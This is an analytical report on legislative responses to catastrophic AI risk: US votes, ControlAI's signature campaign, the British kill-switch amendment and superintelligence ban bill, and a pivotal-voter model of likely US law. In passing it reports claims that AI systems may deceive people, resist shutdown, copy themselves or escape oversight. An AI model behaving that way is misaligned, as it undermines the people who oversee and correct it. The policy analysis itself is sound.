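The AI votes with the largest majorities did not concern catastrophic risk. On 1 July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a ten-year block on state AI laws from Trump's tax and spending bill. Marsha Blackburn, a Tennessee Republican, led the effort after giving up on a compromise with Cruz that would have shortened the block to five years. She wanted states to be able to protect children and musicians until Congress passed its own rules. Many Democrats wanted to preserve state consumer protections more generally, and some Republicans objected to the federal government overriding state laws. Cruz had championed the block but voted to remove it after the compromise collapsed.

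Thom Tillis of North Carolina was the only senator who voted to keep it. In September 2026, he was one of the Republicans who contradicted Trump's dismissal of the dangers. The 2025 vote is therefore a poor test of concern about catastrophic AI risk, because it would count every senator except Tillis as concerned.

The House passed the Take It Down Act by 409 votes to 2 on 28 April 2025, with Republicans Thomas Massie and Eric Burlison voting against it. The act makes it a crime to publish intimate images without the consent of the people shown, including AI-generated deepfakes, and gives websites 48 hours to remove an image after a victim's request. Its Senate sponsors, Cruz and Klobuchar, could not reach a deal on catastrophic risk the following year. Intimate images were probably an easier subject for them because identifiable people were already being harmed and the act did not change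 state AI laws.

Trump signed it on 19 May 2025. That December it was the only enacted law in Steptoe's *Federal AI Legislative Tracker* (2025). Congress also passed some AI provisions that month in the annual defense act, covering how the military and intelligence agencies assess and use AI, according to Tech Policy Press' *December 2025 US Tech Policy Roundup*. As in 2022, however, members voted on the entire defense package.

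## The campaign statement signed by legislators in Britain, Canada and Germany

ControlAI, the group that briefed congressional offices before the September warnings, has recruited most of its supporters in Britain. It asks legislators to sign a short statement and publishes the names of those who agree. Every signer has endorsed the same words, so nobody has to judge how far each legislator's own remarks acknowledge the risks. But a campaign group chose the wording and whom to ask. The statement is also milder than some descriptions of it.

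### What a British signer endorses

The British version of ControlAI's *Campaign Statement* begins by noting that Nobel Prize winners, AI scientists and heads of AI companies have said that reducing the risk of extinction from AI "should be a global priority". In agreeing to this opening, a signer accepts only that these experts have expressed that view.

The signers themselves praise specialised AI for boosting growth, innovation and public services, but state that superintelligent systems "would compromise national and global security". This claim is stronger than saying such systems might be dangerous. The statement does not specify how the damage would happen, so a signer could be thinking of a system that nobody can shut down, or of a hostile government with a very capable one.

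Finally, signers ask the UK to keep "its promise to introduce binding regulation on the most powerful AI systems". Labour made that promise in its 2024 manifesto, so a Labour MP can sign without opposing party policy. In *AI superintelligence regulation is what we owe voters of this generation* (2025), Alex Sobel, the Labour MP for Leeds Central and Headingley, pressed his party to keep the promise. He later became the campaign's most active supporter in the Commons.

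Signing the statement counts as acknowledging a grave danger, but not as supporting a ban. But ControlAI's *Superintelligent AI*, a page that calls for prohibiting superintelligence, presents the signers as supporters of its "campaign on preventing extinction risk from AI", so a reader could easily conclude that they all want a prohibition.

Individual signers ask for different things. Viscount Camrose, a former AI minister, wants global rules with "tripwires" for very powerful models, along with tests and off switches, according to City AM's *MPs push for stricter AI rules as UK lags*. Luciana Berger, a Labour peer, fears that superintelligence could be an existential threat. But she also told Ahmed (2026), in *Should AI be formally recognized as a national and global security threat?*, that success would include "serious and significant investment" in Britain's own AI.

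### The count by date, chamber and party

The list had 90 names in November 2025. It passed 100 in the week of 11 December, according to a ControlAI blog post quoted by California Insider. An assessment of the campaign on the Effective Altruism Forum, by lgonza and a co-author, puts the number at 125 by 5 May 2026. Ahmed reported more than 125 at the end of July, and ControlAI used the same figure in August.

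Recruitment therefore averaged about six names a month from November to May and then apparently slowed. However, "more than 125" is a minimum, so it may leave out some new names, and by the summer ControlAI was also seeking support for a ban.

In mid-May the public list had 120 different names, with one MP listed twice. The table compares the number of signatories from each body with its total membership before the May elections in Scotland and Wales.

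| Body | Signers | Members | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| House of Commons | 44 | 650 | 7% |
| House of Lords | 44 | About 800 | 5–6% |
| Scottish Parliament | 16 | 129 | 12% |
| Senedd (Wales) | 9 | 60 | 15% |
| Northern Ireland Assembly | 7 | 90 | 8% |

lgonza counts 93 supporters at Westminster, five more than the public list, and the same 32 in the other legislatures. The missing five may simply not have appeared on the page yet. The assessment also puts ControlAI's share at about 8.9 percent of all parliamentarians, but 125 is only about 7 percent of the roughly 1,730 members of these five bodies. The higher figure seems to include the devolved signers but not their colleagues who did not sign.

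The shares are highest in the Scottish and Welsh legislatures, which have little power over the subject because national security is Westminster's responsibility. Both countries held elections on 7 May, two days after the count of 125, and the Senedd has grown to 96 members. Some signers have probably left office since, so the total may overstate how many current legislators support the statement.

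The list does not include parties, but the 44 MPs are divided very unevenly among those for which they won their seats in 2024.

| Party | Signers | MPs elected in 2024 | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Labour | 25 | 411 | 6% |
| Scottish National Party | 5 | 9 | 56% |
| Green | 4 | 4 | 100% |
| Plaid Cymru | 4 | 4 | 100% |
| Conservative | 3 | 121 | 2% |
| Liberal Democrat | 1 | 72 | 1% |
| Alliance | 1 | 1 | 100% |
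| SDLP | 1 | 2 | 50% |

Every Green and Plaid Cymru MP elected in 2024 had signed. In the five smallest parties in the table, 15 of 20 MPs had signed, compared with 29 of 604, or about 5 percent, in the three largest. A small party can take up an issue as a group, and its MPs have less reason to worry about embarrassing a government they might join. Labour ministers also have to support government policy in public. But even if 100 Labour MPs held government posts, signers would make up only 8 percent of the party's other MPs.

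Conservatives are much more common among the peers who signed than among the MPs. At least 15 of the 44 peers are Conservatives, compared with three of the MPs. The party has about twice as many peers as MPs, but that doesn't fully explain the gap. Many of these peers are former ministers with little to gain from pleasing the party's leaders, and none of them has to stand for election. The campaign may also have had better introductions in the Lords once a few well-known Conservatives had signed.

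### From a cold approach to a signature

ControlAI's method has five steps:

1. **Approach.** Staff contact a legislator, usually without any introduction, and ask for a meeting.
2. **Briefing.** They explain the risk of extinction from superintelligence, in person or online, and answer questions.
3. **Signature.** They ask the legislator to support the statement.
4. **Public statement.** They encourage signers to speak about the risk in their own words. Lord Browne, a former defence secretary, wrote for the campaign that the dangers could be "catastrophic—even existential".
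5. **Parliamentary action.** Signers ask questions, hold debates, and propose amendments and bills, sometimes with ControlAI's help.

The later steps are better evidence of what a legislator thinks. Browne addressed extinction directly in his remark, whereas the statement he signed only reports that others worry about it.

About three full-time advisers did this work in Britain, out of a staff of 9 to 15. lgonza reports more than 160 meetings by May 2026 and says about 48.5 percent of the politicians who did not already support the campaign signed after meeting ControlAI. This rate excludes anyone who signed by email or before the meeting began.

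If each of 160 meetings was with a different politician who had not yet signed, the meetings would have produced about 78 of the 125 signatures, and the other 47 or so would have come in some other way. Some of those other signers may already have been worried and only needed someone to ask them.

The success rate also leaves out everyone who ignored the request for a meeting, and ControlAI has not published how many people it approached. Legislators who agree to a briefing about extinction are probably more open to the idea than those who ignore the request, so the fact that half of those briefed signed is a poor basis for estimating how many of the others would.

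Emails from the public seem to have mattered less than briefings. ControlAI's British subscribers sent politicians more than 10,000 emails, which lgonza credits with 5 to 10 signatures. That is one signature for every 1,000 to 2,000 emails, compared with about one for every two briefings. The emails may have helped in other ways, for example by persuading an MP to accept a meeting.

The person who leads the briefings had expected Labour and Conservative members to react differently. After more than 140 meetings, she thought a lawmaker's background mattered more than party. A degree in computer science and an interest in problems that require international cooperation, such as climate change, both made a difference. Many lawmakers were surprised to learn that nobody programs an AI system to deceive people or resist shutdown, and that developers do not know how to prevent such behaviour reliably.

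One parliamentarian interrupted her halfway through to ask what they could do about it. She now brings up practical steps earlier in the conversation so that the problem seems less hopeless.

Parliamentary staff and MPs had also warned ControlAI that nobody would sign anything containing the word "extinction". Legislators did sign, which supports the view that campaigners can mention the worst outcome openly. But this evidence is weaker than it seems because the signers attribute the extinction warning to other people. A fairer test would be to ask legislators to sign a sentence such as "I believe that AI could cause human extinction."

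### How the campaign compares with others

The assessment on the Effective Altruism Forum is the most detailed study of whether the campaign worked, but it is not independent. Its writers belong to Torchbearer Community, which some of ControlAI's staff founded and which collaborates with ControlAI. They also let ControlAI comment on a draft. The writers disclose all of this and invite criticism.

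They compare the campaign with eight others in Britain and conclude that it was among the fastest and cheapest at recruiting parliamentarians. The closest match is Zero Hour, which has won support for a climate and nature bill from 192 MPs and 54 peers in about five and a half years, or roughly 45 parliamentarians a year. ControlAI has recruited 94 a year.

Among MPs alone, ControlAI signed up about 46 in 16 months, or 35 a year, the same rate as Zero Hour. ControlAI's overall lead over Zero Hour comes from peers and members of the devolved legislatures. The People's Pledge, which campaigned for a referendum on EU membership, signed up 87 MPs in a year.

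The calculation also uses December 2024 as ControlAI's start date. ControlAI says its British briefings began in November, and the person who leads them has said September. A September start would lower the overall rate from 94 a year to about 75, still well above Zero Hour's.

ControlAI had a harder subject than most of the other campaigns. Voters had been arguing about Europe and climate change for decades, while few MPs had heard of superintelligence. ControlAI also started with no contacts in Parliament. The People's Pledge, by contrast, was chaired by a wealthy Labour donor, and Boris Johnson signed it within ten days.

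But speed does not show how much effect the campaign had. MPs were also hearing about AI from the news, constituents and AI companies, and some would have become concerned anyway. The writers do not estimate how many. ControlAI could measure the campaign's effect by randomly choosing which legislators to approach first, then checking whether they spoke about superintelligence more often than those not yet approached.

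The writers also acknowledge that the legislators' support might never lead to a law. Friends of the Earth's "Big Ask" campaign for a climate law began in May 2005 with a coalition of more than 100 organisations, and the government announced a climate bill 18 months later. ControlAI had no comparable promise after 18 months.

Part of the reason may be that the industry and its supporters met ministers far more often than ControlAI did. According to the assessment, ministers held at least 530 documented meetings on AI with the industry and its supporters from late 2024 to the end of 2025, and about one with ControlAI. The group had concentrated on backbenchers and peers, who can draw attention to a problem but seldom decide what the government does about it.

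### Two Lords debates and a "kill switch" amendment

Lord Fairfax, a Conservative signer, secured the first House of Lords debate on superintelligence on 8 January 2026. In the transcript on Parallel Parliament (2026), he asks the government to protect humanity from risks "including extinction" and says he fears there may be only about five years to do so. Signing the statement did not require him to express this fear.

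The Lords returned to the subject on 29 January. According to a transcript on Westminster Brief, one speaker drew a comparison with the Warnock committee, which proposed British rules on embryo research in the 1980s, including a 14-day limit on experiments before scientists could keep embryos alive that long. This is a good precedent for regulating a technology before it exists, but the 14-day limit is easy to check, and researchers have no equally simple test for whether an AI system is close to superintelligence.

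In March, Sobel proposed New Clause 12 (NC12), an amendment to the government's Cyber Security and Resilience Bill. ControlAI helped to draft it, and 11 MPs from Labour, the Conservatives and Plaid Cymru co-sponsored it. The co-sponsors included two signers with very different politics, Labour's John McDonnell and the Conservative Sir Desmond Swayne.

NC12 would let the government make regulations giving a minister "last-resort" powers to shut down data centres, or the AI systems they run. Westminster Brief's *Cyber Security and Resilience (Network and Information Systems) Bill* (2026) has the full text. The minister would need reasonable grounds to believe three things:

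- an important network or information system had been compromised
- an AI system running in a data centre had caused or contributed to this, whether or not a person was directing it
- the result could plausibly be large-scale disruption of essential services, serious damage to national security, or severe, large-scale harm to people.

The minister would have to report to Parliament within seven days of using the power. Data centres would need secure communications with the government and equipment that let them comply, and they would have to hold regular emergency exercises. Operators could challenge the minister's action in the High Court.

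Sponsoring NC12 is good evidence of concern about catastrophe, but not specifically about loss of control, since the power would also cover a criminal using an obedient AI system. A separate, more specific part of the clause would require the government to report every six months on possible causes of such emergencies, including AI that can "escape human oversight".

The power would be limited. Berger told Ahmed that Britain relies completely on American and Chinese models, and a British minister could not switch off a computer in Texas. *An AI kill switch ‘only solves half the problem’ with national security* (Kelly, 2026) reports a related objection, that British firms also need to depend less on foreign technology.

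MPs debated the bill on 16 June and voted on three amendments. Valerie Vaz MP's *Cyber Security and Resilience (Network and Information Systems) Bill* records that they rejected one, on reducing dependence on foreign technology, by 255 votes to 77. Peers were still calling for a kill switch in September, so the Commons evidently did not add new clause 12 (NC12). Two signers, Baroness Kidron and Lord Clement-Jones, later proposed a Lords amendment to test whether the bill's definition of a digital service covers AI models.

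### The Artificial Superintelligence Security Bill

On 8 September 2026, the day Jacob Coxon announced his resignation from Anthropic, Sobel introduced a bill drafted by ControlAI that would ban the development, deployment and operation of superintelligence in Britain. Sobel told MPs that a superintelligent system would be "a rogue power stationed inside our data centres", able to improve and copy itself and resist attempts to shut it down. This warning is clearly about losing control of AI, whereas the campaign statement could also refer to misuse.

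According to Pinsent Masons' *Lawmakers seek ban on 'superintelligent' AI*, the ban would cover AI that can seriously damage national security because it can "neutralise, displace, circumvent, subvert, or render ineffective" the human authorities responsible. Breaking the ban would be a crime punishable by large fines or prison. The government would also have to monitor and restrict the technologies that could lead to superintelligence, and seek a worldwide ban.

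The definition depends on what a system could do to the authorities, which nobody can safely test by letting it try. In practice, the restrictions on earlier technologies would probably matter most. Restrictions that are too broad could stop useful research, while ones that are too narrow could let a developer get most of the way to superintelligence legally.

Three days later, more than 70 MPs and peers asked the prime minister, Andy Burnham, to support the bill and to use Britain's 2027 G20 presidency to build "a coalition of the willing". Stan (2026) reports in *70 UK lawmakers want a superintelligence ban, No 10 says no* that the signatories included 15 former ministers and a former head of the civil service.

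This letter is better evidence of support for a ban than the 125 signatures on the statement. If all the letter's signatories had been among the 93 Westminster supporters in May, about three quarters of those supporters would have moved from wanting regulation to wanting a ban. The real share is lower because at least one signatory, the broadcaster and peer Floella Benjamin, was not on the May list.

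The government said the bill was not the right approach and, according to Figueiredo (2026) in *UK govt won't back ban on superintelligent AI*, was exploring narrower measures on national security risks. Without government support, the bill had almost no chance of passing. Sobel had used the Ten Minute Rule, which gives a backbencher a few minutes to argue for a new law but doesn't guarantee time to pass it. Parliament's record shows only a first reading for an earlier private member's bill on AI regulation, introduced in the Lords in March 2025.

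Sobel's bill was due for its second reading, the main debate on its principles, on Friday 13 November. That reading probably did not take place, since *Ben Lake to lead first Commons debate on regulating advanced AI* (Davies, 2026) describes a debate six days later as the first on the subject in the Commons chamber. Lake, a Plaid Cymru signer who was due to lead that debate, planned to call for binding rules on the most powerful systems and for international cooperation led by Britain.

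### What changed in the government's position

The government had never dismissed the danger outright. In December 2025 Kanishka Narayan, then a junior technology minister, told Parliament that the possibility of superintelligence "must be taken seriously", according to Parallel Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence* (2025). But ministers preferred to let existing regulators deal with most AI. When Lord Goldsmith, a Conservative signer, asked about international regulation of superintelligence in September 2026, the government replied that "most AI systems are regulated at the point of use", according to UK Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026).

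That approach works for a chatbot that gives bad medical advice, because a health regulator can act when a clinic uses it. But it is poorly suited to superintelligence, because a system could escape during training or testing, before anyone officially uses it.

In October the government proposed its own AI amendment to the cyber security bill. According to Telecompaper's *UK govt moves to enhance protections against AI cyber threats*, the amendment would help officials learn how AI security incidents happen and prevent more of them. In *Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms*, Smith (2026) warned that it would give the government very broad discretion to inspect AI companies anywhere in the world and test their products. The amendment is much narrower than a ban on superintelligence, but in one respect it reaches further than NC12, which covered data centres.

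Burnham went further on 30 November, when he told a committee of senior MPs that countries must agree on the principle that "humans must always retain control over AI systems" and warned about AI that could build itself. *We need to draw a line in the sand* (Prime Minister's Office, 2026) sets out his plan for a "Manchester Compact" on AI safety during the G20 presidency. The signatories of the September letter had asked him to use the presidency for an international agreement prohibiting superintelligence, but he did not propose a prohibition.

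ControlAI may have helped bring this about, and it had briefed the prime minister's office under Burnham's predecessor, Keir Starmer. But there are at least two other explanations. In *Today's AI debate with Andy Burnham*, Byrne (2026) writes that Burnham took up many principles from a report that Byrne's own Commons committee had published a fortnight earlier. Burnham quoted a letter he had just received from the government's AI Security Institute, which warned that companies were using AI to build their next models. The summer's hacking incidents could have influenced all of them.

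A list of signatures can miss many concerned legislators. *Guardrails for growth* (2026), a report by the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee, identifies gaps in British law, including the lack of controls on AI inside companies and of a "power to stop" dangerous systems. Of the committee's eleven members, who come from three parties, only Labour's Chris Bloore was on ControlAI's list in May.

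### Canada: one signature for a whole party

Canadian signers endorse a stronger text than British ones. The Canadian version of ControlAI's *Campaign Statement* describes superintelligence as AI that can escape human oversight and "autonomously compromise national security". It still attributes the warning about extinction to experts, but its signers ask Canada to negotiate an international "trust but verify" system to prohibit superintelligence, so they all support a ban.

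The page names 13 Canadian legislators, nine MPs and four senators. One of the MPs, Martin Champoux, signed "on behalf of the MPs of Bloc Québécois", a party that wants independence for Quebec and runs candidates only there. ControlAI claims more than 30 Canadian supporters, which makes sense only if it counts the Bloc's MPs individually. The party won 22 seats in 2025, but one of those MPs, Simon-Pierre Savard-Tremblay, now sits as an independent and signed separately. The remaining 21 Bloc MPs and the 12 people who signed for themselves add up to 33.

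Counting the Bloc MPs separately changes which party seems most concerned. Among the 13 names, Conservatives are the largest group, with four MPs and a senator, followed by three Liberals. If the total is 33, nearly two thirds of supporters are from the Bloc. The share of the 343-member House of Commons supporting the statement also rises, from under 3 percent to more than 8 percent.

The clearest way to report the result is as 12 individual signers and one party endorsement. Champoux's signature is good evidence of the Bloc's position, and perhaps of how its MPs would vote, because Canadian MPs usually vote with their party. It doesn't show that each of them has thought about superintelligence or would have signed alone. If one member's signature counted for the whole party, persuading a few party leaders could add hundreds of names.

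lgonza reports that a single member of ControlAI's staff met 100 Canadian lawmakers in about nine months. Twelve individual signatures would be a much lower success rate than in Britain, although ControlAI may have held some of those meetings before it had a Canadian statement to offer. The stronger request probably explains part of the difference. An MP who would happily sign a call for regulation might hesitate to endorse an international ban.

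### Germany: one name on an unfinished page

The German version of ControlAI's *Campaign Statement* lists one supporter, Matthias David Mieves, a Social Democrat in the Bundestag, Germany's lower house of parliament. Its text is mostly copied from the Canadian version. It calls for protecting Germans from superintelligence but calls on Canada to negotiate the prohibition. It also invites members of the House of Lords to sign.

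Mieves presumably agreed to a corrected version, perhaps in German. Until ControlAI publishes that version, his name is evidence that he supports the campaign in general, but not that he endorsed any particular sentence. One signer among 630 members is too few to support any conclusion about German parties.

### Signatures compared with graded remarks

A signature is easier to interpret than the remarks that Claude and GPT-4o graded for the American counts. Readers can quickly check the statement and the name. Signers from different parties agreed to the same words, so the party totals do not depend on a grader's judgement.

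But the list of signatories leaves out politicians who express the same concern without joining the campaign. Burnham's remarks about human control would probably earn him a good grade in the AI Risk Record, yet he isn't on ControlAI's list and his government opposed Sobel's bill. Politicians worried about superintelligence may also refuse to sign because they dislike the campaign or its wording, or because they are ministers or party leaders, who rarely sign petitions addressed to them.

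The 7 percent of the Commons who had signed by May are not comparable with the 30 percent of the incoming US Congress who got an A or a B, because British MPs had to agree to a particular text and the available breakdown of those who signed predates the September panic.

The list's most serious gap is that it leaves out the politicians who declined to sign. About half of those who met ControlAI as non-supporters did not sign, and the group does not say how many belonged to each party. If it met 40 Labour MPs and six Conservative ones, the 25 Labour signatures and three Conservative ones would be success rates of 63 and 50 percent, and most of Labour's lead would reflect whom ControlAI had met. If it met 40 from each party, the rates would be 63 and 8 percent, and the parties would really differ in their willingness to sign. ControlAI could settle this by publishing how many members it approached,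 met and signed up in each party, without naming anyone who declined.

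## What a bipartisan split does and does not show about future regulation

Many people count worried legislators because they want to know whether Congress will regulate advanced AI. They often reason that members of both parties are worried, so regulation is coming. But that follows only if several other things are true:

- The worried members want a law, and not just voluntary action by AI companies.
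- Enough members want the same law.
- The leaders who control the agenda let them vote on it.
- The bill has enough votes to survive a filibuster in the Senate and a presidential veto.

Legislators who are concerned about AI do not always support a law to regulate it. Thom Tillis rejected President Trump's claim that the danger is a hoax, but he wanted the industry to work out its own rules first, after which Congress "could codify some of them". Roll Call's *AI threats confront a Congress far from erecting guardrails* (2026) also quotes Speaker Mike Johnson, who said the companies could regulate themselves.

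### Reasons to expect a law in 2027

Amram counted 42 senators and 120 representatives who take catastrophic risk seriously, and calls congressional action in 2027 "tractable". Action would be more tractable after "warning shots" or another media event like Jacob Coxon's resignation. Amram admits that Trump is a problem, but thinks he has never been very committed to specific policies and might change sides if the public did. Trump is also unpopular and in his last term, so more Republicans may be willing to defy him.

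The founders of the House AI Safety and Innovation Caucus think the parties can agree on limited safeguards. George Whitesides told Newsweek that doing nothing or banning AI was "a false choice". Members of both parties have already written several narrow bills together. In addition to the kill switch and incident reporting bills, Republican Mike Lawler and Democrat Josh Gottheimer have proposed national standards for tracking AI agents and revoking their access (Giella, 2026, *What Trump has said about AI kill switch as Democrats take Congress*). But Whitesides said it was time to "build" a consensus, which suggests he doesn't think Congress has one yet.

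In a Quinnipiac poll cited by Newsweek, 91 percent of Americans said the country should establish safety guardrails for AI. This is weak evidence of support for any particular bill, because people who want age limits for chatbots and people who want a ban on superintelligence could both agree with that statement.

Ed Mills, a policy analyst at the investment bank Raymond James, thinks the probability of legislation is "much higher than people anticipate". In the Reuters report carried by AsiaOne, he said a crisis could build enough support to overcome President Trump's opposition. Democrats could also add AI rules to one of the bills that Congress must pass every year, which Trump would find harder to veto.

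Investors may have expected something similar. Technology shares fell sharply two days after the election, partly because investors feared that the new Congress would slow AI development. But they also worried that the enormous spending on AI would not pay off, and the fall in share prices does not show how much each fear contributed.

### Reasons for doubt

Members still disagree about what to do. In mid-September, Gold and Wu wrote that there was "no consensus" in Congress. Later that month, Nix (2026), in *The Fight to Rein In AI Is Dividing Washington*, also found little agreement on what action to take. Roll Call reported that no bill seemed to have a critical mass of support. By December there were three major rival proposals to regulate frontier AI, as well as the narrower bills and the proposed ban on superintelligence.

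Leaders can also keep a popular bill from getting a vote. In September John Barrasso, the second-ranking Senate Republican, did not expect the AI discussions to produce anything the Senate would vote on. Republican senators hardly discussed AI regulation at their policy lunch that week, even though Trump had called the danger a hoax the day before. The Senate also blocked a bill by Republican John Kennedy to require an emergency shutdown button for AI systems. A single objection may have been enough to stop it, because senators often try to pass bills quickly by unanimous consent.

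Democratic leaders will control the agenda from January, but they may not put catastrophic risk at the top of it. Two days after the election, Chuck Schumer said one of his priorities would be protecting consumers from the energy costs of data centres. A Democratic Congress could pass several AI bills without passing any on extinction or loss of control.

Before the midterms, Trump promised to become "Mr. Veto" if Republicans lost their majority. He has also argued that new guardrails are unnecessary because the government already has "tremendous CRIMINAL and REGULATORY power" over AI companies.

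Another reason for doubt is Thomas Massie's complaint that technology executives use their money to shape the laws that govern them. If he is right, the likely result is a law that suits large AI companies, not necessarily the absence of a law. OpenAI, for example, wanted Congress to pass one. But the industry doesn't always win, as the 99–1 vote on state AI laws and Senator Darlene Graham's defeat showed.

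### How many votes a law needs

A bill can pass either chamber with a simple majority, but opponents in the Senate can filibuster it, prolonging debate indefinitely unless 60 senators vote to end the debate. Overriding a presidential veto takes two thirds of those voting in each chamber, or 67 senators and 290 representatives if every member votes.

The table compares these thresholds with Amram's counts. The last column shows the case in which all 56 members of the Senate Democratic caucus and all 260 to 262 House Democrats vote for the bill.

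| Threshold | Votes needed | Members with an A or a B | Shortfall | Republicans needed if all Democrats vote yes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Senate majority | 51 | 42 | 9 | 0 |
| Ending a filibuster | 60 | 42 | 18 | 4 |
| Overriding a veto in the Senate | 67 | 42 | 25 | 11 |
| House majority | 218 | 120 | 98 | 0 |
| Overriding a veto in the House | 290 | 120 | 170 | 28–30 |

The worried members are too few to pass a bill in either chamber, let alone override a veto. But their number is a poor predictor of whether a bill would pass, even if every grade is right, because members can vote for a bill without ever having mentioned a catastrophe. A Democrat might support mandatory testing out of loyalty to the party, or to protect customers from faulty software. A member with an A could vote against a bill because it overrides state laws.

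### Krehbiel's pivotal voters

In *Pivotal Politics* (1998), the political scientist Keith Krehbiel argues that a bill's fate usually depends on the member whose vote would end a filibuster or override a veto, rather than on the member who gives it a simple majority. In his model, this is why successful bills usually have support from both parties, and why Congress often gets stuck even when one party controls Congress and the presidency.

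In the model, each senator has a position on a line, which here runs from 0 (no federal rules on advanced AI) to 100 (a complete ban). Each senator votes for the bill or current policy, whichever is closer to their own position. When senators are ranked from strictest to most permissive, the 60th is the filibuster pivot and the 67th is the veto pivot. If a bill is stricter than current policy and the 67th senator prefers it, the 66 stricter senators do too, so the Senate can override a veto.

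The pivots also limit how strict a law can be. Suppose current policy is at 10 and the 60th senator is at 30. That senator will accept bills up to 50, because 10 and 50 are both 20 points from 30. In general, a pivot at *p* will accept bills up to 2*p* − *q*, where *q* is current policy.

If the president is at 12, he will sign nothing stricter than 14. Supporters of a stricter bill must win over the veto pivot in the Senate, the 67th senator. If that senator is at 20, the strictest bill that can survive a veto there is at 30, even though 60 senators would have accepted one at 50. The House has its own veto pivot, the 290th representative, who could lower the limit further.

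If a Democrat at 60 reads about rogue AI agents and moves to 90, total worry in the Senate rises, but the 67th senator is still at 20 and the limit is still 30. If the Republicans clustered around 20 move to 25 instead, the limit rises to 40.

A lecture on the model from MIT OpenCourseWare uses family leave as an example of gridlock. President George H. W. Bush vetoed bills that would have guaranteed workers unpaid leave. In 1992 the Senate voted 68 to 31 to override him, but the House vote, 258 to 169, fell short of two thirds. The policy became law in February 1993, about two weeks after Bill Clinton took office. The change of president decided the outcome, rather than any change in how many members of Congress cared about family leave.

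According to the same lecture, moderate policies are hard to change. Congress has passed few rules for frontier AI, so current policy is probably near the permissive end of the line. This gives some support to the hopeful forecasts, because if the veto pivots in both chambers want even slightly stricter rules, some mild bill should be able to pass.

However, positions on AI policy don't all fit on one line. Two senators could both be at 40 on testing and still reject each other's bills because they disagree about whether to override state laws. The model also assumes that any bill with enough support will get a vote. Maria Cantwell, who is due to chair the Senate Commerce Committee, opposes a light-touch approach and does not want a weak federal standard to override state laws. She could refuse to advance the only kind of bill that Trump would sign.

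### Why concerned Republicans matter most in 2027

The same number of worried senators, say 42, can produce different votes depending on their parties. Suppose the Senate has 56 Democrats, who all vote for a bill out of worry or party loyalty, and the only Republicans who join them are the worried ones. If 40 Democrats and two Republicans are worried, the bill gets 58 votes, too few to end a filibuster. If 30 Democrats and 12 Republicans are worried, it gets 68, enough to override a veto. Another worried Democrat would add no votes, because that senator would have voted for the bill anyway.

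Democrats may not stay united. Newsroom America's *Democrats Win House and Senate, Handing Trump a Congressional Check* (2026) reports that the party won Senate seats in Texas, Iowa, Kansas and South Carolina, where its senators may want to show independence. If three Democrats opposed a bill, supporters would need seven Republicans instead of four to end a filibuster, and 14 instead of 11 to override a veto.

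Four Republican senators may already be willing to support some kind of AI safety law. Josh Hawley co-wrote the testing bill, Kennedy proposed the emergency button, and Ted Cruz and John Thune have been negotiating a bill on catastrophic risks with Amy Klobuchar. But these are three different bills, and there is no sign that Cruz or Thune would vote for Hawley's. Many Democrats might vote against Cruz and Thune's draft because it would have overridden state laws.

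Overriding a veto would be much harder. Only 24 House Republicans signed the May letter on AI and hacking or helped found the caucus. Even if all of them returned in January and voted to override a Trump veto of a strict AI bill, Democrats would still need at least four more. Signing a letter about software security is also much easier than voting to override a president of one's own party.

Abolishing the filibuster, which the Democrats could do with a simple majority, would not solve this problem, because a vetoed bill would still need 67 votes in the Senate.

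The most likely new law in 2027 is therefore one that Trump is willing to sign. Juan Londoño of the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, makes the same argument in *The New Congress Has a Unique Opportunity for a Sensible Approach* (2026) and welcomes the result. He suggests that the threat of a veto will favour light-touch rules over the heavier ones some members want. Smith, in *What the Blue Wave Means for AI Policy* (2026), is a little more optimistic about federal action and predicts that the midterms could bring a national standard but won't end the patchwork of state laws.

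A serious AI accident could quickly change these forecasts by making dozens of Republicans afraid to vote against regulation, or by persuading Trump that signing a bill would make him more popular. The summer's break-ins were not enough, so it would probably take something that directly harmed many voters.

### Does a bipartisan bill have a better chance?

Sponsors often advertise support from the other party as a sign that their bill can pass. Harbridge-Yong, Volden and Wiseman (2022), in *The Bipartisan Path to Effective Lawmaking*, tested a related idea with data on all public bills introduced in Congress from 1973 to 2016. For each member in each two-year Congress, they calculated the share of co-sponsors from the other party on each bill the member sponsored, then averaged those shares. For example, one Republican had two Democrats among five co-sponsors on one bill and two among three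 on another, for an average of 53 percent.

They compared this share with a score for how far each member's bills progressed, from introduction to law. The average score is 1. They also compared each member's results across different Congresses, to separate the effect of co-sponsors from that of the member's general talent, and allowed for seniority, committee posts and several other influences.

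Bipartisan support seemed to help. An increase of one standard deviation, about 19 percentage points, in the share of a member's co-sponsors from the other party was associated with a score higher by about 8 percent of the average in the House and 6 percent in the Senate. The advantage was greatest when roughly half of a member's co-sponsors came from each party, and it was about as large in polarized Congresses as in less polarized ones.

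In the House results, moving from the minority to the majority party had about nine times the effect of that rise in cross-party support, and becoming a committee chair had about 33 times the effect. On this evidence, the Democrats' new control of the committees should affect the progress of AI bills far more than adding a few Republican co-sponsors would.

The study measures the success of members, so it does not give the odds that an individual bill will pass. It also can't fully account for selection. A member who starts working on a popular subject, such as care for veterans, will probably attract co-sponsors from both parties and pass more bills. Comparing that member with their own past record removes the effect of personality but not the effect of choosing an easier subject.

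The best-known figures on bipartisan laws have a more basic selection problem, because they count only bills that passed. Quorum's *Enacted Bills with Bipartisan Support at 20-Year High* (2018) reports that 70 percent of the laws enacted up to that point in the 2017–2018 Congress had co-sponsors from both parties. That is the share of laws that were bipartisan, not the chance that a bipartisan bill becomes law. Suppose members introduce 10,000 bills, half of them bipartisan, and 300 become law, including 210 of the bipartisan ones. Then 70 percent of the laws are bipartisan, but only about 4 percent of the bipartisan bills passed, compared with about 2 percent of the others.

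Even bills with majority support often fail to pass the House. First Branch Forecast (2018), a newsletter about Congress, examined House bills with at least 218 co-sponsors, enough to pass them if every co-sponsor voted yes. Of the 307 substantive ones, only 86 became law or reached the Senate, while 198 never moved beyond introduction. House leaders had presumably decided to spend the chamber's time on other matters.

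Some members may also prefer that no bill passes. In an article from Vanderbilt University (2023), Harbridge-Yong pointed out that inaction can benefit conservatives who want to limit the size of government. Republicans who oppose AI regulation can get what they want without passing a bill, so they have less need to compromise than members who want new rules.

The first FRONTIER Act shows that a balanced list of sponsors guarantees little. Three of the five co-sponsors of the bill, led by Republican Jay Obernolte, were Democrats, close to the most favourable share in the study. Within months, the Democrats had their own version, which no Republican sponsored.

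### Two bills with overwhelming support

The Take It Down Act and the Kids Online Safety Act both had huge majorities, but only one has become law.

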